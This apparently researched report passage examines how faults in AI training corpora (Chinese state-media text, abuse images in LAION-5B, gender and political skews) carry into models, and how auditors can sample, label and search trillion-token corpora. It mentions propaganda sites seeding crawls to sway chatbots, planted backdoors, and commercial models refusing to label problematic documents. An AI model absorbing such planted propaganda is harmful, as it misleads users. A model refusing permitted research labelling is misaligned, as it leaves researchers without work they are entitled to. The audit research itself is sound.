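Researchers compared documents with two collections of text from the Chinese state. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, one contained 530,694 newspaper articles traced to scripts written by the government, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. The researchers broke every document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored how similar these were to the sequences in the state articles,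 on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, which means that two matching articles of equal length without internal repetition share at least a fifth of their sequences.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), 24% matched. Many of the matches were probably not on official sites, because newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repost the same wording. A list of sources would therefore not have revealed them. Waight and colleagues also note that the 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio is less striking than it sounds, because Wikipedia makes up very little of any web crawl.

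The researchers then tested whether such text affects a model by giving Llama 2, an open-weight model, additional training on state articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). The experiment shows that state text can shift a model's answers, but not how large the shift is when such text makes up 1.64% of a corpus and is mixed with other training data.

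For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had only indirect evidence. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from the web in general, which suggests that the developers had trained on such text. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models were more favourable to a government in its own language if its press was less free. These last two results could have other causes, such as differences in what ordinary people write in each language, and the researchers describe the comparison between countries as correlational.

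*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search to 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. The problem is likely to be worst in languages like Uyghur, where developers have little other text to choose from. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

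DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, almost certainly to influence chatbots. But a developer's filters may remove such pages before training.

### Who found the faults and who fixed them

Outsiders found most of these faults, and they needed access to the data to do so. An accurate description of LAION-5B would have listed its sources and its filters for illegal content without revealing the abuse images. The C4 audit also needed documents that had been removed from the corpus. ImageNet is a partial exception because its own team did the audit, although members of the public had already complained.

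Problems in public datasets were not found quickly. ImageNet's team took ten years. LAION-5B came out in 2022, and people noticed signs of abuse images well before the Stanford team began, but nobody with access to PhotoDNA and partners who could lawfully check the results had investigated them. The Stanford team had both and needed about three months.

ImageNet's team and LAION corrected their own datasets, the Tiny Images curators withdrew theirs, and Dodge and colleagues, who had audited C4, supplied an alternative version of it. Correcting a dataset does not fix models already trained on it or other datasets with the same fault. Prabhu and Birhane found that a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent still used at least 315 of the categories the ImageNet team had rejected.

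As with Olmo 3, all of these datasets were public, so only open developers' faults came to light. Prabhu and Birhane could not examine JFT-300M, a private Google collection of more than 300 million images. However, they found photographs of children used without consent in Open Images, a related public dataset, which made them suspect similar problems in JFT-300M. Thiel expects that other image generators have the same problem as Stable Diffusion to varying degrees, and notes that the team could investigate Stable Diffusion only because its makers were open about their data. The team did not scan any public datasets other than LAION's (Fortune, 2023).

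Birhane and colleagues' test with portraits is one of the few direct comparisons between models trained on public and private data. OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on 400 million private image-caption pairs, chose "human being" for 13.4% of the faces, while the model trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of the same size, chose it for 18.6%. The test is crude, so this is weak evidence about the private data, but it gives no reason to think that the private data was cleaner.

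## Whether bias in the data predicts bias in the model

An audit of a corpus can help prevent biased models only if the biases it finds also appear in models trained on that corpus. To check this, some researchers look for the same biases in existing corpora and the models trained on them. Others change the data, retrain the model and see whether its biases change. A comparison can cover thousands of words at once, but only an experiment can show that the data caused the bias.

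### Gender in LAION-400M and its models

Girrbach and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons, using software-generated labels for the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. They first examined images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of these images was 57% higher than their share of the whole dataset. The share of people labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares labelled White and East Asian were each 22% lower.

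A caption with a crime-related word could be about a victim or a judge rather than a criminal, but the tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. For Middle Eastern people the figure was 40%, the highest of any racial group.

To find out whether models learn associations like these, the team measured the same bias in the data and in the models. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appeared at least 100 times in the dataset. For each word, they collected the captions that contained it and kept those whose images showed only women or only men. They measured data bias as the proportion of these images that showed women.

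They then tested versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. CLIP turns each text or image into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists (cos) measures how well a text matches an image. The bias of CLIP for a word *c* is

*d*(*c*) = [ mean cos(*x*, *c*) over *x* in *F* − mean cos(*y*, *c*) over *y* in *M* ] / sd of cos(*w*, *c*) over all *w* in *F* and *M*

where *F* is a set of images of women and *M* a set of images of men. The top of the fraction is how much better the word matches the women than the men. Dividing by the standard deviation (sd), which measures how much the match varies from image to image, puts all words on the same scale. Suppose that "nurse" has an average match of 0.26 with the women and 0.23 with the men, and that the standard deviation is 0.03. Its score is then 1, a strong lean toward women. A word with no lean scores zero.

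To measure bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion, the team generated up to 100 usable images for each word and calculated the proportion that showed women.

Data bias and model bias were closely related. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84 for CLIP, depending on the test photographs, and 0.80 for Stable Diffusion. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Girrbach and colleagues say that the data predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias, which is the R² of the best straight line through the points.

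To see what R² means, suppose someone has to guess, for each word, what percentage of Stable Diffusion's images show women. If they know nothing about the words, their best guess is always the average. Say their typical error is then 20 percentage points, so their average squared error is 400. Now suppose they can look up each word's percentage in the dataset and use the straight line to turn it into a guess. An R² of 0.64, roughly the figure for Stable Diffusion, means that their average squared error falls by 64%, to 144, and their typical error falls to 12 points. The data helps a great deal, but an auditor who predicted the model's bias from it would still make errors 60% as large as someone who ignored it.

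Some of the remaining error probably comes from imprecise measurement, since a percentage based on 100 images is uncertain by about five points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect associations also matter. A model could link a word to women because it often appears with a second word that appears with women. Replacing the straight line with a curve improved R² by only one to three percentage points.

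The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few images showed people who were not White. The software labelled about 28% of people in the dataset as White and about a quarter as many as Black, and it could not assign a race to more than half. If a word appears with 100 people, only about seven of them will be labelled Black on average, and chance could easily make it four or ten. This gap is serious because the most lopsided associations in the data were racial. In the portrait test by Birhane and colleagues, a model trained on a dataset with only slightly more hateful captions was far more likely to label Black men as criminals, which suggests that simple counts may predict racial bias badly.

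Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, yet LAION-400M predicted the model's bias about as well as it predicted CLIP's. Girrbach and colleagues had expected the two datasets to be similar. An auditor could therefore have made these predictions from a similar public dataset, without seeing the one the developer used.

### Whether models exaggerate the bias in their data

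A high correlation means that the model's output includes more women for the words that have more women in the data, but the model could still under-represent women for every word. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares how often women and men appear with various occupations in Dolma, an open text corpus, and in the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. The proportions were strongly correlated, but the model under-represented women relative to the corpus in every occupation.

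Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's bias is more extreme than that of its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for it in Stable Diffusion. They generated images for 62 occupations using four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. They defined amplification as

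*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women among the generated images and *T* the percentage among the training images. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which suggests that the model makes stereotypes much worse.

Most of this difference came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics included the mechanic's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never included gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that also leave it out. Among images with such captions, only 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated images.

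Captions and prompts also differed in other ways. A training caption with the word "president" might be about the head of a basketball team or a local business association, while the model usually drew a national leader. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated images only with training images whose captions were worded like the prompts and did not mention gender, average amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points.

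The figure of 0.68 understates how much the model amplifies bias, because many captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always generates the gender stated. For captions that do not mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. That is still small, which supports the view that the model mostly reproduces the patterns in its data.

People who use the model still encounter the original gap of 12.57 points, though. They write short prompts that don't mention gender, and the pictures they get are more stereotyped than the training images for the same occupation. An auditor who counted the women among the training pictures of engineers would have predicted 25% and been badly wrong. A better prediction required reading the captions and knowing how people would word their prompts, so a table of totals in the developer's documentation would not have been enough.

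The model's bias is also hard to state because it changes with the wording of the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, but "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A single gender ratio for attorneys in the corpus could not predict both results.

### Political opinions

Ceron and colleagues compared corpora and models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. They used three families of models whose corpora barely overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI). They analysed a random sample of between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining corpus. Only about one document in twenty took a political side, and among those there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

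The team used another AI model to judge whether each document supported or opposed each policy. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus has a stance of (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*). For example, 300 documents in favour and 100 against give a stance of 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the team asked them whether they agreed with 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries, such as "childcare should be free for at least three days a week". Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, in 72 versions, so that the result didn't depend on a single wording.

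Across seven pairs of a model and a corpus, the average correlation between the two sets of stances was 0.88. This is higher than the correlations for gender in LAION-400M, but it is weaker evidence because each correlation uses only eight points, one for each issue. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 ran from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and the interval included zero. Averaging the seven results adds little evidence, since five of them come from versions of Olmo 3 and all of them use the same eight issues.

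The pretraining corpora all take similar stances, which is a bigger problem for using this result to argue for publishing training data. The average correlation between the stances of different corpora was 0.96. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.88 with its own corpus, which correlates at 0.96 with another. The model's correlation with that other corpus must then be at least 0.71 and would typically be about 0.84 (0.88 × 0.96), so an auditor could predict the model's opinions almost as well from that other corpus as from the model's own.

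The corpora are still not necessarily interchangeable. The Pile (Pythia's corpus) and RefinedWeb (Falcon 2's) were about twice as one-sided on economic policy as the Olmo 3 data. Researchers could show the value of seeing a particular corpus only by finding that such differences carry over to the models, and three model families are too few to establish that. In one case, a prediction based on the corpus would have been wrong. Pythia alone leaned slightly toward restricting migration, although its corpus leaned the same way on the issue as those of the models that opposed restrictions. The corpora may also be less alike than they appear, because the same AI model judged all the documents and could have made the same mistakes in each corpus.

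Ceron and colleagues found that data and models share a political lean, but they say this result is not causal. It does not show that changing the balance of the documents would shift the model's answers by a corresponding amount.

### Swapping pronouns

To test whether bias in the data causes bias in the model, researchers need the exact training data, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They can then go back to a checkpoint, edit the data that came next and repeat the rest of the training. Any difference from the original model beyond the effects of chance must come from the edit. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, describes an early experiment of this kind.

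The researchers went back to the point where training was 93% complete, with 21 billion tokens left. They replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, changed nothing else, and finished training. They did this for four models of different sizes. For one of them, they also repeated the experiment with the last 21% of the data edited.

The researchers then tested the models on choosing the pronoun that referred to a person in a particular occupation. After the edit, models of every size chose the stereotyped pronoun less often. The largest of the four, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the opposite one. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A second test also showed less bias, but its results varied so much during training that the researchers were unsure how far to trust it.

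This is good evidence that pronouns in the data affect gender bias in the model. But the edit was extreme, since no real corpus lacks the word "he", and it came at the end of training, where it may have had more influence than the same edit spread over the whole corpus. The models may also have become more likely to use feminine pronouns in general, which would make them look less stereotyped on male-dominated jobs even if they associated those jobs with men as much as before.

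In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more selective edit with a newer family of models, swapping the gender of pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations in the test. Gender bias fell again. They present this as one use of a general procedure in which researchers choose test questions on which a model shows some behaviour, find the training documents that seem relevant to those questions, edit the documents and retrain.

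Nadkarni and colleagues also show how hard it is to find the documents that give a model its knowledge or biases. The usual methods look for documents that contain the same words as the question or that a search engine ranks as similar. In the experiments, the documents found in these ways did not fully account for the models' knowledge or biases. Some matches are accidental, as when a page mentions both Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital. Other documents may contribute without containing the expected words. An auditor who searches a corpus for the source of a bias faces the same problem, and usually cannot retrain the model to check whether the documents found caused it.

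### Different corpora and different random seeds

Developers usually change training data by adding or removing sources, changing filters and mixing corpora, rather than by swapping pronouns, and an auditor would like to predict the effects. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues studied more than 780 checkpoints from several families of language models. Their main tests were CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 sentence pairs, and StereoSet, with 2,106. The sentences in each pair differ by a few words, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so a model with no overall preference scores 50%.

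For each pair of sentences, they first used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly the group ("Italy") was associated with each of the two descriptions in a sample of the training data, counting words that appeared within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more on pairs where the training data favoured it more, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The relationship did not exist before training, but it appeared within the first 2,000 steps and persisted on both tests and in both model families they examined, OLMo 2 and Pythia.

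In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias score rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the model learns stereotypes the same way it learns language, by picking up which words tend to occur together. If so, filtering out offensive documents could not remove every stereotype, because many of the sentences the model learns them from would be harmless on their own.

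The effects of changing the corpus were much less regular. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size that other researchers had trained in the same way on different selections of data for the DataDecide project. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests. But it moved race scores in opposite directions, so only one test would have supported an auditor who blamed Reddit for racial stereotypes. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

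Mixing two corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, did not produce a steady change from one score to the other:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mixture | StereoSet bias score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The model trained on three parts DCLM-Baseline to one part Dolma was more biased than the models trained on either corpus alone. This could be due to a real interaction between the corpora or to chance. A model's training depends partly on its random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the model's starting parameters. Yahia and colleagues examined ten small Pythia models trained on the same data with different seeds, and found that their StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. The typical difference between two such models is therefore about 1.2 points. If seeds matter as much for the larger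 models in the table, most of the differences between those models are no bigger than the differences expected between two runs on identical data. Even the peak at 75% DCLM-Baseline is not far outside that range.

Chance may explain another odd result. Several of the DataDecide models were trained on versions of Dolma with certain sources removed. All of them scored higher than the model trained on all of Dolma for stereotypes about physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and about religion on StereoSet. It is more likely that the full-corpus model happened to score low in these categories than that each of the missing sources had been reducing these stereotypes.

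Both categories are small. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, and the scores of the ten Pythia models on them differed by up to 19.44 points, or 14 pairs, although the models' training data was identical. If each model had decided every pair by tossing a coin, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores would have been about 18 points on average. The test is therefore too small to show whether different seeds produce models with very different biases about appearance. On the whole of CrowS-Pairs, the scores differed by no more than 3.94 points.

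An auditor can use a corpus to predict that a model will tend to favour stereotypes, and on which kinds of sentence it will do so most strongly. These experiments give little reason to think that anyone can predict the effect of removing one source, or a model's exact score on a narrow category. Better tests and several training runs for each corpus would show how much of this uncertainty is noise.

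### How far post-training changes bias

Pretraining data could still be a poor guide to a finished model's biases if post-training removed some or added new ones. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) by swapping post-training data between models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, mostly unrelated to social groups. One is the framing effect, as when a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

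They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the collection of example answers that developers had used to post-train each one. They trained both models on both collections, three times each with different seeds. Models with the same pretraining ended up with more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from those answers. For example, whichever answers they had learned from, most OLMo models were less likely than a neutral judge to let the believability of a conclusion affect whether they accepted a valid argument, while most T5 models were more likely to.

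The grouping was significant but loose. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when the members of each group are close together and far from the other group. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by example answers and 0.014 for random groups. To save computing power, they had used a form of training that adjusts only a small number of added parameters, which might leave more of the pretrained model's behavior in place. However, the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had post-trained in full.

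OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in data, so the experiment cannot show that the pretraining corpus determines the biases. Post-training also had a large effect. Before it, both models scored close to zero on the believability test, which runs from −1 to 1. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The direction of the bias that post-training brought out depended on the pretrained model, so an auditor with only the pretraining data or only the post-training data would have had trouble predicting it.

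Yahia and colleagues found that post-training made little difference to social stereotypes. In three small models, it changed the strength of the preference for occupational stereotypes by between −9% and +14%. They also added random noise to the word for the group in a sentence, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotype. They then replaced part of the disrupted internal calculation with undisturbed values from either the same model or its counterpart from before or after post-training. Both sources restored the preference about equally well, which suggests that post-training had left the underlying mechanism in place.

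These tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, but chatbot users see only its answers. A model could learn never to state a stereotype in its answers and still assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but the results were unreliable for the smaller models, which tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question. *How far can bias go?* reports that the gender bias of post-trained OLMo models varied with the settings used to generate text, while that of the pretrained model was stable.

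Political opinions seem to follow the same pattern as stereotypes, at least in Olmo 3, the only model family for which Ceron and colleagues had data from every stage. Its positions leaned the same way before and after post-training, but mostly became stronger. The example answers contained fewer political documents than the pretraining corpus but were more one-sided, with more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Because both datasets lean the same way, these results can't show how much each contributed. But an auditor who saw only the pretraining corpus would have missed the most lopsided data.

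None of these studies shows what happens when a developer sets out to remove a bias. Ceron and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained models to be less left-leaning and shifted them slightly. Commercial developers can put far more effort into post-training than academics, so the finding that ordinary post-training leaves biases mostly intact may not hold for their products.

### Whether representative data makes a model unbiased

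Shen and colleagues claim that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, and the evidence mostly supports both parts of that claim.

Representative data can still produce a biased model because reality is often unequal. A corpus that accurately reflected who works as an engineer would teach a model that engineers are usually men. A balanced corpus could also produce a biased model. Suppose half the engineers in an image dataset were women, but captions mentioned gender mainly for the women. Most of the images captioned simply "engineer" would then show men, and judging by Seshadri and colleagues' results, so would most of the model's images for that prompt. Balanced pretraining data also does not prevent bias that comes from post-training.

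The other half of the claim rests on giving some documents extra weight in training. One could object that this is another way of making the data representative, since showing a document to the model three times has much the same effect as including three copies. The pronoun experiment is stronger support. The largest model in that experiment came to favour the opposite of gender stereotypes after an edit to the last 7% of its training data, although the other 93% kept its original, skewed pronouns.

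Bias in the data can still help to predict bias in the model. Smoking is neither sufficient nor necessary for lung cancer, but it is one of the best predictors of the disease. Similarly, the gender balance of captions predicts much of the variation in an image model's gender bias, even though a developer could break the link. Shen and colleagues' argument does mean that the data alone can't prove a model biased or unbiased. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires the training data of high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, to be "sufficiently representative". A developer could meet that requirement and still release a biased system, so a regulator would have to test the system as well. An audit of the data can help to decide what to test for.

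## How to examine a corpus too large to read

The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 nominally contains 6 trillion tokens, or about 4.5 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 34,000 years to finish it. A workforce of 150,000 could read it in a year of full-time work, but at $15 an hour their wages would come to $4.5 billion. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their largest Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million.

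Publishing such a corpus is useful even though nobody, including its developers, will ever read all of it. The developers know their data through samples, searches, and software that labels documents, and outsiders with a copy can use the same methods. Outsiders can also try data attribution, which starts from something a model wrote and estimates which documents contributed to it.

### Sampling

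A random sample can estimate how common something is, however large the corpus, as the example of pages about Roma people showed. Ceron and colleagues lacked the computing power to analyse the whole Olmo 3 mix, so they sampled 500,000 documents from it, leaving out code and mathematics. They found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.73 to 1.82.

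Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If a fault affects a share *p* of the documents, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A fault that occurs in one of every 10 million documents would appear in about 387 of the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix. A sample of 500,000 documents has only a 5% chance of containing even one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, an auditor would need a sample of about 30 million. The documents average about 1,150 words each, so one person working full-time would need more than a thousand years to read that sample.

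An auditor who reads 500,000 documents without finding a given fault can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that it affects fewer than about six documents in a million. The full mix could still contain 23,000 documents with that fault, far more than an attacker would need to plant.

Auditors are more likely to find a fault if they can guess where it is. Suppose it occurs only in one topic, which makes up 1% of the corpus, and affects one in 100,000 documents on that topic. A sample of 300,000 of those documents has a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault. The Stanford team that found abuse images in LAION-5B used this approach, starting with the entries that software had rated most likely to be unsafe.

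The results also depend on whether the auditor samples documents or tokens. Academic PDFs make up 2% of the documents in the Olmo 3 mix but 14% of the tokens, because they are long. An auditor who picks documents at random will rarely see one. To sample each kind of text in proportion to its share of the training tokens, the auditor should pick tokens at random and read the documents around them.

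### Labelling every document with a model

An auditor can have an AI model read the entire corpus instead of reading a sample themselves. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this with little computation. They wrote about 8,000 words of instructions for judging a document, had several leading models label a varied collection of documents, and trained three small models to imitate the labels. The small models give each document 18 labels, which cover its subject, its quality, whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, and how far commercial interests slant it.

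The team used the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters, to label more than 3 billion documents from public corpora, and published the labels. Other researchers can now filter those corpora on modest hardware without paying to label them again. The team also used the model to check how another developer had sorted the pages of Nemotron-CC, a public web corpus, into five tiers of quality. The top tier included pages that were mostly marketing.

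Errors in a model's labels can be much larger than the sampling error. When Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles that people had labelled, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If it missed documents at the same rates in the Olmo 3 mix and made no other mistakes, the true ratio of left to right would be about 2.25, well outside the interval of 1.73 to 1.82, which accounts only for sampling error. On a small set of documents from the corpus itself, the classifier identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones, which would make the ratio about 1.94.

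Some of this error can't be removed, because people also disagree about the right answer. Two people labelled 200 of the documents for Ceron and colleagues, and their agreement ranged from 0.89 for environmental protection to 0.48 for financial policy, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Idahl and colleagues checked their labels against those of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading Google model, rather than against human labels. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 for agreement with Gemini, where 1 would be perfect. They warn that the two models could share biases, in which case high agreement would hide their errors. They also found that commercial models sometimes refused to label problematic documents, so the team had to label some by hand. An auditor looking for the worst material in a corpus could easily run into the same refusals.

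False alarms are the main difficulty in finding rare faults. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the documents with the one-in-10-million fault and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the documents without it. In the Olmo 3 mix, it would flag 348 of the 387 faulty documents along with 3.87 million others, so only about one in 11,000 flagged documents would have the fault.

The auditor could then give the flagged documents to a second, better model. If that model had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, about 4,200 documents would remain, 313 of them real cases. One person could read those in two months. This method finds most of the faulty documents, whereas the sample of 500,000 would probably have contained none. But assuming unrelated mistakes is optimistic, since developers train many models on similar text and often on other models' answers.

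### Whether cheaper models remove the obstacle

In 2025, researchers still thought it too expensive to label a whole corpus with a large model. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, in which a model with 140 million parameters learned to imitate the labels of one with 405 billion. The Olmo team simplified that classifier further and used it to sort its entire web pool by topic. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports labelling 23.6 billion documents in 12 categories with a model of 500 million parameters, which took 512 processors about a week. This model imitated a much larger one, and its agreement with other labellers was within 3% of the larger model's.

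This approach is now cheap. Idahl and colleagues' model can label a million documents in 10.3 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Labeling the Olmo 3 mix would take about 40,000 processor-hours, or $80,000 at $2 an hour. Its documents are longer than those in the speed test, so $100,000 is more realistic, which is about 4% of what the largest Olmo 3 model cost to train.

A small model can only apply the labels it has learned, so an auditor with a new question may prefer to pay for a general-purpose model. Google charges $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its cheapest option for simple data processing. If the auditor sends 500 tokens of instructions with each document and asks for a 20-token answer, the input is 5.93 trillion tokens of text plus 1.94 trillion of repeated instructions. The input costs $1.97 million and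 the answers cost another $0.12 million.

Google halves its prices for customers who submit work in batches and wait for the results. Chinese open-weight models can be even cheaper. The blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* lists DeepSeek's own off-peak rates. Doubleword, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, offers an earlier version of the model for much less.

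| Model and provider | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of labelling the Olmo 3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, standard | $0.25 | $1.50 | $2.1 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $1.2 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, batch | $0.125 | $0.75 | $1.0 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash from Doubleword, batch | $0.05 | $0.09 | $0.4 million |

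These figures are rough, partly because different models split text into tokens differently. *SwaFlow* (2026) counted 6.35 trillion tokens in the same mix, 7% more than the Olmo team did. The length of the answers affects the cost far more. If Gemini wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each label, the output alone would cost $5.8 million at the standard price.

This probably helps explain why published estimates vary so much. *LittleLearner* (2026) puts the cost of labelling FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of about 1.3 trillion tokens, at $46 million with a Gemini Flash model, and calls this "prohibitively expensive". Reading that much text with Flash-Lite would cost about $325,000 at its current price. The rest of the estimate would have to come from a more expensive model, longer instructions or longer answers.

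Prices sometimes rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the input price of V4 Flash from $0.14 to $0.22 off-peak and $0.44 at peak times, according to the reseller APIYI (2026). The newer V4.1 Flash lowered the off-peak price to $0.15.

Even so, the cost of reading a corpus is no longer a good reason to keep it private. A developer or regulator could afford any option in the table, and a university group could afford the small model. Lower model prices help less with errors in the labels, because people still have to check a sample, and finding enough examples of a rare fault takes a large sample. The labels also cover only the questions someone thought to ask, so labelling a corpus for commercial bias and personal information would not reveal a planted backdoor.

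### Searching for words

Searching is better than sampling for finding a rare document if the auditor knows some of its words. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would be slow, so search tools build an index first. Two early tools for training data were the ROOTS search tool, which covers the corpus of the multilingual model BLOOM, and What's In My Big Data?, which counts and searches text in several public corpora. A later tool, infini-gram, can search trillions of tokens for a phrase of any length.

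Infini-gram uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. Take a corpus that consists of "the cat sat on the mat". The software considers the text that starts at each word and runs to the end, and sorts these six pieces alphabetically:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

All the places where a phrase occurs are now next to each other. To count "the", the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it, which are 5 and 6, and gets two. To find each one, it looks at the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain its target, and repeats. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps. The index stores only the positions, not the pieces of text.

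OLMoTrace applies this index to a model's answers. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe it as the first system to trace answers to a full training set of trillions of tokens in real time. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens, in 3.2 billion documents, on which the Allen Institute trained its largest OLMo 2 model, including the post-training data. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A passage may not run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.
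2. Keep the most distinctive passages. The software multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps those with the lowest results, about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge passages that overlap, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's request and the model's answer. The ranking formula, BM25, is a standard one in keyword search.

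The first step is the hardest, because an answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible passages. The software avoids checking them all by looking up the text from each starting point to the end of the answer. Suppose the answer is "the cat ran" and the corpus is the one above. The phrase is not in the list, but in alphabetical order it would come just before entry 5, which also begins with "the cat". The longest match is always found at the start of one of the two entries on either side of that position, so one lookup per starting point is enough.

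On 98 test conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, OLMoTrace's search took about 4.5 seconds on a machine without AI processors. In one example, the model correctly solved a competition math problem, and OLMoTrace showed that one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data.

Many matches are less useful. An AI judge rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation, and 55% of the top five. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool can show ten pages with those words. The model may have learned the fact from any of them, from hundreds of others, or from pages that word it differently.

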